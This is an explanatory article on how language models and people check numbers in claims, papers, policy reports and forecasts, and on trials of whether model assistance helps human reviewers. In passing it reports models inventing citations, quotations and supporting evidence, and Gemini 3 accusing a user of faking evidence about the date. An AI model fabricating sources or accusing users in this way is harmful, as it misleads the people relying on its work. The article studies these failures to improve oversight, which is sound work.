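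The models' written reasoning helps explain the misses. In the 2025 study, models often assumed a minus sign was a typo and ignored it, or used the evidence to fill in a number hidden in the claim. One model treated $330,000 as close enough to $300,000. In effect, the models corrected the claim and then judged the corrected version. That is helpful when answering a question, but a checker needs to report the mistake. One precaution is to have the model copy the figure, unit, date and population from both the claim and the evidence before it gives a verdict. Ordinary code can then calculate the ratio of the two figures.

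False alarms are the bigger problem. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims. At that rate, if 5% of a document's figures were wrong and the model caught 90% of those, fewer than one in five of its flags would be right. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because the researchers had removed the fact-checkers' conclusions from the evidence, and the remaining evidence may not always have proved the claim.

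Adding examples of altered claims to the prompt made this trade-off worse for some models. With examples, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 88% of the claims with an added minus sign, up from 59%, but accepted only 63% of the unaltered true claims, down from 72%.

Training raised the share of altered claims that Qwen3-8B caught from 62.8% to 97.7%, and lowered the share of true claims it wrongly rejected from 14% to 7%. The choice of training examples was crucial. A version trained only on unaltered claims accepted 96% of the true claims but caught just 9% of the altered ones. Its training data included no believable claims that were false only because of their number, so training never required it to compare the two figures.

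Training helped most with values within 25% of the correct one and least with values more than 100% off. Sanity checks look for large errors, so training helps them less than the average improvement suggests.

Aarnes and Setty also tested the trained model on VitaminC, a set of claims paired with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence that contain different numbers. Its accuracy was 78%, compared with 91% for the untrained model. It accepted $24.9 million as support for "more than $25 million", apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers were close. This error would matter in policy papers, which often use phrases such as "at least" and "up to". Training on both kinds of example raised accuracy to 98% on both tests.

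All these results assume that somebody has already found the right evidence. A checker that has to search for it will do worse.

### Values that don't match similar papers

Instead of looking for evidence on one claim, a checker can compare a value with those in many similar documents. Xie, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-based Scientific Literature Analysis Using Peer Context Outlier Detection*, use this method to find mistakes that language models make when they copy results out of scientific papers. Their program turns each paper into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that papers on similar topics are close together. It then gives each value a score:

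score = sum over similar papers of (*a* × similarity + *b* × difference)

Here the difference between the two values is measured as a fraction of the field's whole range, and *a* and *b* are weights. The program flags any paper whose score exceeds a threshold.

For the main test, the researchers generated 168 artificial papers in six fields and altered 42 of them, a quarter, using values three to five times outside the normal range. The program flagged 53 papers, including all 42 altered ones, so 79% of its flags were right. It wrongly flagged 11 of the other 126 papers, a false-positive rate of 9%. With the same detection and false-positive rates, only about one flag in five would have been right if 2% of the papers had contained an error.

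The paper's main claim is a precision of "up to 98%", which comes from a second test in which the program found 49 of 50 altered papers. But 49 of 50 is a detection rate. Calculating precision, the share of flags that are right, also requires the number of false alarms, which the paper doesn't give.

The planted errors were also easy to find. In computer science the values were accuracies, normally 70% to 95%, and tripling one gives more than 200%, which is impossible regardless of what other papers report. Another weakness is that the formula adds similarity to difference, so an ordinary value can get a high score just because the paper has many close neighbours.

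Even a better formula would flag real discoveries, because the score measures only how unusual a value is. Until 1986, no known material was a superconductor above about 23 kelvin. In 1987 researchers reported one that worked at 93 kelvin, and this method would have treated that result like a planted error. It would also miss a mistake that all the similar papers share, and might flag the one paper that got the value right.

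Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish an error from a legitimate difference in experimental methods, and recommend using it to decide what people should review first. Reviewers can quickly check for copying mistakes by looking for the value in the paper. A value that does appear there may still be wrong, or it may be the most interesting result in the collection. Similarly, a policy programme listed at a seventh of the usual cost could reflect a mistake or a better way of doing things.

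### Reports drafted with AI

The best-known failures in AI-drafted policy reports are invented citations, not wrong numbers. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on the welfare compliance system. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model. None of the numerical checks described here would have found those errors.

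This doesn't show that the numbers in such reports are sound. Anyone can search for a cited paper and find that it doesn't exist, but a wrong number is hard to notice until somebody recalculates it or finds the original. Invented citations also make numerical errors harder to find, because a figure credited to a non-existent study has no original to compare it with. Before testing the size of any figure that a recommendation depends on, the checker should therefore open the cited source and confirm that the figure is there.

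The Aqua Book, the British government's 2015 guidance on checking analysis, distinguishes verification, which means checking that the analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that it suits its purpose. It also says that the amount of checking should be in proportion to the risks. In the insulation example, verification would confirm that $3 billion divided by 40 million is $75, while a reviewer doing validation would ask why the paper divides by 40 million when only 10 million homes need insulation.

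## Checking forecasts

A checker can test a forecast before its outcome is known. The checker can calculate the growth the forecast implies and compare it with physical and economic limits, find out how often similar events have happened, and see whether the forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other.

In November 2026, for example, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, projected that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 (reported in Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that the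 projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, so it depends on the policies governments have adopted or announced.

### The growth a forecast implies

The implied annual growth rate is

growth = (final value ÷ starting value)^(1 ÷ years) − 1.

Dividing 1,000 by 485 gives 2.06, and the fifth root of that is 1.156, so the projection implies growth of about 16% a year. A common mistake is to divide the total growth of 106% by five, which gives 21% because it ignores compounding. Another is to count 2025 to 2030 as six years, which gives 13%.

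The natural comparison is with recent growth, which was 17% in 2025. The table shows where other rates would lead.

| Annual growth | Source of the rate | Use in 2030 (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | IEA forecast for all electricity | 579 |
| 14.4% | IEA projection for data centres, April 2026 | 950 |
| 15.6% | IEA projection for data centres, November 2026 | 1,000 |
| 17% | All data centres in 2025 | 1,063 |
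| 50% | AI-focused data centres in 2025 | 3,683 |

For the projection to hold, growth therefore has to continue for five more years at slightly below its latest rate. But one year is a short baseline. REGlobal, an energy website, notes that data centres' electricity use accelerated sharply from about 2017, so 16% would look high against an average that went back further.

The last row shows the result of extrapolating the most dramatic figure available. In April the IEA expected the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, which means growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. Anyone who disagrees with that projection has to explain why growth will slow less, or more, than the IEA expected.

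The agency's earlier projections for 2030 were similar. In 2025 it projected 945 terawatt-hours, according to The News International's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, and in April 2026 it projected 950. This similarity makes a misprint unlikely, but the three projections aren't independent, because projections from one agency probably share many assumptions.

A checker can also test the forecast in Kitson's article that data centres' carbon dioxide emissions will rise by 70% while their electricity use roughly doubles. Dividing the growth factor for emissions, 1.70, by the one for electricity use, 2.06, gives 0.82, so emissions per unit of electricity would have to fall by about 18%. That seems possible, since the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable generation will grow by 8% a year, more than twice as fast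 as total demand.

### Physical and economic ceilings

A year has 8,760 hours, so 1,000 terawatt-hours a year is an average demand of 114 gigawatts. The 2025 figure works out to 55 gigawatts, which leaves 59 gigawatts to add.

The loosest upper limit on data centre growth is the world's electricity supply. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the IEA's forecast of 33,600 terawatt-hours for 2030, up from 28,200 in 2025. Data centres would use 3% of the 2030 total and account for just under a tenth of the increase. Their use would grow by 103 terawatt-hours a year, about a tenth of the annual growth the IEA expects in renewable generation. If data centre use and total demand kept growing at the same percentage rates after 2030, data centres would use all the world's electricity by about 2062. Their growth must slow at some point, but this limit doesn't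 require it to slow by 2030.

A checker should take both world totals from the same edition of the statistics. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, a more recent update, gives world consumption in 2025 as 28,600 terawatt-hours. This differs from the earlier figure by 400 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all data centres used that year.

Checking a percentage also means checking which total it refers to. The News International reports that data centres will consume about 3% of global "energy" by 2030, but the 3% refers to electricity. The IEA equates 13 exajoules with 3% of the world's final energy consumption, so the total is about 433 exajoules, or 120,000 terawatt-hours. The 945 terawatt-hours in the article would be about 0.8% of that, so writing "energy" instead of "electricity" overstated the share almost fourfold.

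Equipment and locations impose tighter limits. The IEA says that shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and high-bandwidth memory for AI chips make faster growth less likely in the near term. Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, but the agency expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030. Even the upper figure is less than half of the 59 gigawatts that data centres would need to add.

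Known construction projects provide another comparison. The headline of *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) mentions 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Capacity is the most a site can draw, and average demand is lower. If the sites ran at 70% of capacity on average, which is a guess, they would use 307 terawatt-hours a year, about 60% of the projected increase. The projection is therefore believable if most of these sites open on time and smaller ones account for the rest of the increase.

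One could easily confirm the 50 gigawatts with a figure that measures something else. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* also gives 50 gigawatts, but for 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom alone. That is 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, which suggests that developers won't build them all. The two headlines also differ on whether AI data centres' demand will double or triple. In the IEA's April report, demand doubles for all data centres and triples for AI-focused ones.

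Money could also be a limit. The spending in Morales's headline is $4 trillion, which would average $800 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion. Investors would have to keep paying for roughly the 2026 level of construction for the rest of the decade. This may be the hardest condition to judge, because it depends on how much money AI makes.

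### How often similar things have happened

A forecast of an event starts from its base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked people for the probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 5 or more somewhere in the world in the next 40 days. The world has more than a thousand such earthquakes a year, or several a day, so the probability is practically 100%.

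Checking forecasts of rarer events takes a little more calculation. Suppose a region has had a severe drought in 3 of the past 60 years, or 5% a year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one drought in the next five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A forecast of 60% would need a specific reason, such as a change in the climate. But three droughts are too few to fix the rate precisely. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 14% a year, which puts the five-year chance between 5% and 53%.

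The choice of comparison matters as much as the arithmetic. A checker could compare the IEA projection with other industries whose electricity use doubled in five years, with data centres' past electricity use, or with the agency's past forecasts. The IEA reports that growth in 2025 matched its earlier projection, but one year is weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

### Probabilities that fit together

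A stricter version of an event can't be more likely than the looser one. Suppose a model gives a 45% chance that data centres will use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 and a 50% chance that they will use more than 1,200. These figures imply a probability of −5% for a total between 1,000 and 1,200, so at least one of them is wrong. The same goes for dates, because anything that happens by 2029 has also happened by 2030.

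In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested ten rules of this kind. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles, all with known outcomes. From these they generated sets of logically related questions, then asked each model every question separately. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini.

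They scored a violation as the profit that a trader betting against the model could guarantee, whatever happens. The model's probabilities serve as the opening prices. For each question, the trader's gain or loss in dollars is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the actual outcome's price after the bet and its price before it.

Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. The trader moves the prices to just under 45% and just over 55%, which add up to 100%. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.6 cents on one price and gains 11.7 on the other. If it doesn't, the trader gains 9.6 cents and loses 8.6. The profit is about one cent either way. For probabilities *a* that something happens and *b* that it doesn't, the formula is

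score = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057, nearly six times as much. The score is higher because the odds differ far more between 1% and 11% than between 50% and 60%. Models rarely give the same probability twice, so Paleka and colleagues counted a set as a failure only if it scored at least 0.01, as the 50% and 60% example does.

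They then compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A positive correlation in the table means less consistent models tended to be less accurate. P(A) is the probability of A, and P(B if A) is the probability of B if A happens.

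| Rule | What must hold | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | Sets o1-mini failed, forecasting sites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording A leaves P(A) the same | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65 |
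| And | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and no more than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41 |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30 |
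| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The consequence rule, which covers stricter thresholds and earlier dates, was one of the rules o1-mini broke least often, but the model still broke it in more than a quarter of the sets. Results on the rules about conditional probabilities best predicted accuracy.

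The combined correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66 with a different score for violations, which measures how far the answers are from those of a consistent forecaster running random simulations. A model's error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with its forecasting accuracy, so consistency predicted accuracy better than general ability did in this group. But the group was small, and with ten rules, two sets of questions and two scores, a few high correlations could easily arise by chance.

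The correlations also compare whole models. They help someone choose a forecaster for questions that won't resolve for years, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions about 2028 for this purpose. The correlations don't show that a particular forecast is more likely to be right if it passes the checks.

Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that replaced its answers with the trader's corrected prices. This made it more consistent on the rules they used for the correction, but didn't reliably make it more consistent on the other rules or more accurate. Although a violation proves that something is wrong, passing the checks is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster who answers 50% to everything would satisfy the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence rules perfectly.

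### People forecasting with an assistant

Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether talking to a model improves people's forecasts. In November 2023, they asked 991 people recruited online to predict six numbers for the end of the year, including a stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the rouble's exchange rate. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to start from base rates, weigh the evidence and give ranges. Others had the same model, instructed to neglect base rates and be overconfident. A control group had a much weaker model, instructed not to forecast.

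People who used the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those who used the deliberately poor one had an average error 28% lower. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. Everyone, including the control group, had some kind of assistant, so the trial doesn't show how much better people did than they would have done alone.

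Much of the odd result comes from one question, about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, in trillions of calculations a second. Many people's answers were far too low, and some seem to have given the price of a bitcoin in dollars instead. An order-of-magnitude check should catch this kind of error. The median answer with the poor assistant was about 100,000 times higher than the others, and much closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the poor one by 29%, though the researchers decided on this comparison only after seeing the data.

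The poor assistant may have helped individual forecasters because its numbers were roughly the right size. When asked directly, it overestimated all six quantities by between 13% and 471%, so it was never wrong by a factor of ten. That would help someone who has no idea of the scale. But excluding the Bitcoin question, the group's median forecast was less accurate with the poor assistant, with an average error of 0.28 on the study's standardised scale, compared with 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the good assistant. This is probably because a shared assistant pulls everyone's forecasts in the same direction.

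These results come from a model that is now three years old. Schoenegger and colleagues recount that earlier in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a forecasting tournament than a strategy that used no information. By October 2025, models had come closer to superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). Based on the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

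On numerical questions, even the best model in Qin and Andriushchenko's 2026 tests gave 90% intervals that missed about one outcome in five, instead of one in ten, so people should treat such intervals as too narrow.

### When the truth looks implausible

All these checks compare a number with information the checker already has, and a language model has little information from after its training data ends. If the quantity has changed a lot since then, the model can flag a correct figure as an error.

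Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model used tools, so the scores aren't quite comparable, but a checker relying only on the 8% score might well wrongly flag 74.2% as a decimal-point error.

The test had hardly any history, so its past scores would have been a poor guide. Scores on other AI tests would have been a better comparison, since many had risen from very low to very high within a few years. Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Growth rates are also misleading for a score with a maximum. The score rose about ninefold in under two years, but another ninefold rise would take it past the maximum.

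The faster a quantity changes, the sooner a checker's knowledge of it becomes misleading. The table uses rates from the IEA's April 2026 report and assumes that they stay constant. The last column gives the time it takes for the true figure to differ from the remembered one by a factor of 9.5. That threshold flags 5% of true claims when estimates have a typical spread of a factor of three.

| Quantity | Change in a year | Gap after two years | Years until a true figure gets flagged |
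|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use of all data centres | 1.17 times | 1.4 times | 14 |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 5.6 |
| Active users of major AI models | 3 times | 9 times | 2.0 |
| Revenue of major AI providers | 5 times | 25 times | 1.4 |
| Energy used for one AI task | A tenth or less | 100 times or more | 1.0 or less |

A model whose knowledge is two years out of date could still check the data-centre projection, but it would reject nearly any correct figure for the energy used by one AI task.

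Models sometimes reject true facts about the present. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 with its search tool switched off. The model denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of faking the evidence he showed it. It accepted the date once he turned search on. We can't tell from one anecdote how often this happens when models check documents.

The forecasts in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial show a milder form of the problem. GPT-4 Turbo had training data up to April 2023 and no internet access. With the good prompt, its two largest errors were on fast-growing quantities. It was 55% too low on the number of AI papers posted to an online archive in December 2023 and 49% too low on Bitcoin's hash rate. Outdated knowledge would produce underestimates like these, though two errors are weak evidence.

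The checker can reduce these false alarms by giving the model today's date and asking for the most recent value it has, its date and how fast the quantity was changing. If the change since then could explain the gap, the model should look the figure up instead of flagging it. For a forecast, the checker should also supply the latest measured value. Suppose a model treated the 2024 figure for data centres, about 415 terawatt-hours, as the 2025 figure. It would calculate that reaching 1,000 by 2030 requires growth of 19% a year instead of 16%, and might therefore call the projection too high.

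## Whether model checks help people catch errors

A model can be good at finding errors and still be of little use to people who act on its findings, because they ignore some correct flags and believe some wrong ones. To measure the benefit for oversight, researchers have to compare people who have the model's help with people who don't.

### People checking on their own

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, such as a search engine. Those who didn't check said that they used AI only for unimportant things, that they trusted it, or that checking would use up the time AI saved them.

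Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check only when they are suspicious will skip the check when the errors are hard to spot.

People can also miss errors when they are trying to find them. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. Each read eight AI-written analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. The participants saw a plain-language account of the method and results, and the researchers had corrected this account wherever it misdescribed the code. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

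The participants found none of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. For example, nobody objected when the AI looked for the spending that would maximise sales only within the range the company had spent before.

One analysis compared two ways of predicting sales and recommended the one with the lower mean squared error, "~133,936,095". That number is hard to judge because it is in squared units of sales, but its square root, about 11,573, can be compared directly with a typical week's sales. An error of that size is more than half of sales if the company usually sells 20,000 a week, which would make the model nearly useless, but only about 1% if it sells a million. The analysis also set aside only 20% of the data for testing, or five or six weeks, so the error figure is unreliable. One participant, a marketing associate, saw no obvious deficiencies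 in the method.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu showed 18 new participants analyses broken into clear steps, and half of the participants also saw two alternatives for each choice the AI had made. The clearer layout seemed to help people notice one simple flaw, which was that the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten people in the first survey noticed it, as did eight of the nine who saw only the steps and four of the nine who also saw the alternatives. With groups this small, the differences could be due to chance. For the analysis with the squared error, the alternatives included measures that are easier to interpret, yet people who saw them found fewer flaws than people who saw only the steps.

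Most of these flaws were in the method, so the surveys don't show how often people miss a wrong number. *Numbers in News Articles*, by Appelman, reports a more relevant experiment with 300 readers. Several of them struggled to recall or recognise the maths errors in news stories. Readers who thought they had noticed an error rated the article lower, whether or not the error was real.

### Court reviewers with quoted evidence

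The clearest evidence that a model can help comes from debt collection. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the lender can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the paperwork supports the claim. Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, and staff spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 granted requests. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

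They built an assistant with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check each legal requirement. It copies the relevant quotations and tables from the case files, and a program discards any that don't appear in those files. The model then recommends a verdict and briefly explains it, and the reviewer can open the highlighted page.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes for each. The comparison uses 204 reviews from each group. Students with the assistant had an average accuracy 5.3 percentage points higher and spent 26% less time on each requirement. On the balance owed, where the amount in the complaint must match the evidence in a sworn declaration, they made 62% fewer errors and took 30% less time. (At 12 cases each, 66 students would have produced 792 reviews instead of 408, so the comparison may rest on fewer students than the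 total suggests.)

Errors fell by 62%, but the students did not catch far more wrong balances. The table shows the counts implied by the published rates.

| Requirement | Faults found without help | Faults found with help | Sound claims rejected without help | Sound claims rejected with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance owed | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 26 of 190 | 9 of 190 |
| Date of last payment | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 42 of 172 | 23 of 172 |
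| Debtor's address | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 25 of 185 | 9 of 185 |
| Amount requested | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 13 of 186 | 18 of 186 |

Total errors on the balance owed fell from 29 to 11. Of the 18 errors avoided, 17 were false alarms and one was a missed fault. The assistant mainly helped students find evidence they would otherwise have thought was missing.

The last row shows the opposite pattern. The reviewer checks that the lender isn't asking the court for more than it did in the original complaint. Total errors fell only from 20 to 19, but students with the assistant found six more faults and rejected five more sound claims. Worledge and colleagues caution that the difference in faults found comes from only one or two cases.

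The students sometimes followed the assistant when it was wrong, but they corrected most of its mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, students using the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although these differences were not statistically significant.

The assistant might improve detection more in a real court than it did among the students, who were already wary and found most faults without help. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although six had serious defects. But court staff know the work better than students and have less time to follow up a quotation, so the improvement could also be smaller.

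### Explanations and source passages

The court assistant gave a verdict, an explanation and a quotation together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested explanations and passages separately. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one true finding was that feeding predators cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22%, while the false version reported a 70% drop in predator sightings.

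One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third had a model's explanation. The first four rows of the table come from the study. The last two follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |
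| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

People with explanations caught about half as many wrong answers as people with passages. Overall accuracy was still not significantly different between the groups, because most of the answers were right and people with explanations accepted nearly all of those. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the difference in errors caught and conclude that explanations save time with little downside.

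If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, as might happen with a better model, the explanation group would have been the most accurate of the three, at about 95%, but would still have missed most of the errors.

Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, but told participants that it would say whether the answer was correct. The model sometimes objected to a false answer anyway, but a model instructed to look for errors would probably have misled people less often. The participants also had no stake in the result, and specialists might have read the explanations more critically.

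People who saw the passages also rejected more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm a list or summary. For those longer answers, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over the passage group was not statistically significant.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared more kinds of help. The task was to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. A model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a confidence score. The model was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and individual people working alone were right on 75.1%.

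The model's accuracy fell to 60.5% on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, below that of a majority vote of people. The researchers compared nine forms of help on these sentences. About 72 people used each form, and a tenth group worked alone.

Showing people the search results and quotations without the model's reasoning or verdict was the only form of help that raised accuracy significantly. When the model's hidden verdict was right, people with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without, so the help did not lower accuracy. Overall accuracy with this help was 73.3%. The paper gives 69.3% for people without help, but its figures for the two cases combine to about 67.4%, so the gain was between four and six points.

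People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better still when the model was right, at 84% to 86%. But they did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong, which cancelled out the benefit. A verdict with a confidence score and no reasoning also led people to repeat the model's mistakes. Showing people two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", made no measurable difference.

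These sentences were the hardest for the model, so its verdicts on them were unusually poor. On the other 1,638 sentences it was right about 92% of the time, and a person who overruled it would usually have been wrong. Jain and colleagues therefore propose accepting the model's verdict when its confidence is high and sending the rest to people, along with quotations. This was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

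Practice may explain part of that gain, because the people with quotations took part later. In a final round, people without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, although each sentence had fewer votes. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. An organisation that tests a tool on new staff may therefore find that it stops helping them, or makes them less accurate, once they have experience.

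### Rough estimates and familiar comparisons

None of these trials gave reviewers a model's Fermi estimate and counted how many wrong figures they then caught. The closest experiments used familiar comparisons, short phrases that restate a number in terms people know. For *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016), people recruited online wrote such phrases for figures in news articles. In three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 participants, the phrases substantially improved people's ability to remember figures, estimate ones they hadn't read and notice altered ones.

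Unlike a flag, a comparison gives readers something to judge a claim by and lets them decide whether it is plausible. For example, the water use given in *Empire of AI* worked out to a glass a day for each resident. A comparison calculated from the claimed figure also doesn't depend on a model's guess about the truth, so a reader can check it with one division.

Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that the benefit lasts and that software can produce the phrases. *To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) compared the areas and populations of countries with those of American states, and readers still understood the figures better up to six weeks later. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of producing comparisons for dollar amounts. It gives the following phrases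 for a $100 million cut to the American military budget.

| Method | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Divide by the population | About $0.30 per person in the United States |
| Choose from objects suggested by the public | About the cost of a private high-end jet |
| Match the subject of the sentence, using Wikipedia data | About 0.01% of the United States military budget |

Participants acted as editors and chose phrases to make news articles easier to read. On average, dividing by the population did about as well as matching the subject, and both beat the public's suggestions. Offering all three was better than offering any one, because preferences varied with the person and the article. The study measured which phrases participants preferred, and those may not be the ones that expose errors. $100 million sounds large when compared with the jet but trivial as a share of the budget, so a checker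 should choose the comparison that bears on the decision.

A model's rough estimate may be riskier than a comparison, because a reviewer who trusts a wrong estimate may reject a correct figure. However, even the deliberately overconfident assistant helped people in the forecasting trial by Schoenegger and colleagues.

In a simple, direct test, reviewers would read documents with and without planted errors, and a random half of the reviewers would also see an estimate the model made without knowing the claimed figure. Distinguishing a detection rate of 70% from one of 50% by the usual statistical standards would take about 90 independent judgments of wrong figures in each group. It would take more if each reviewer made several, because one person's judgments tend to be similar. The errors should vary in size, since rough estimates catch large errors much better than small ones.

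### What organisations report

GiveWell, which recommends health charities in poor countries, tried using models to find weaknesses in six areas of its research between May and September 2025. Its report *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the procedure. Staff gave a model their research report on an area and a summary of the academic literature, and told it to draft 20 to 30 criticisms, discard any that the research report already covered, and keep the 15 or so that were newest and most important. The team responsible for each area then reviewed the output.

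| Area | Criticisms (approximate) | Worth following up | New to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of malnutrition | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Bed nets | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs | Not given | 3 | 0 |

In the five areas with a count, 14 of about 85 criticisms (16%) were worth following up, close to the 15% that GiveWell reports. The rest were unlikely to affect its conclusions or were based on misunderstandings of its work. By December 2025 its staff had the impression that the useful share had risen to about 30%, but they hadn't measured it, and the models have improved again since then.

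Staff spent about 75 minutes on each report, including an hour reading the output. In those five areas, that is about 27 minutes for each criticism worth following up and an hour for each new one. That may be little time for GiveWell, which had directed over $380 million to bed nets alone, although it didn't expect major changes to its grants as a result. GiveWell found the method most promising for the subjects it had studied least.

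The models often estimated a criticism's effect, such as a 15% to 25% fall in cost-effectiveness, without any solid basis. GiveWell suggests this may be because the models couldn't read its spreadsheets, which span many linked sheets. The models also supported some reasonable criticisms with evidence that doesn't exist, including focus groups in Kenya and Malawi.

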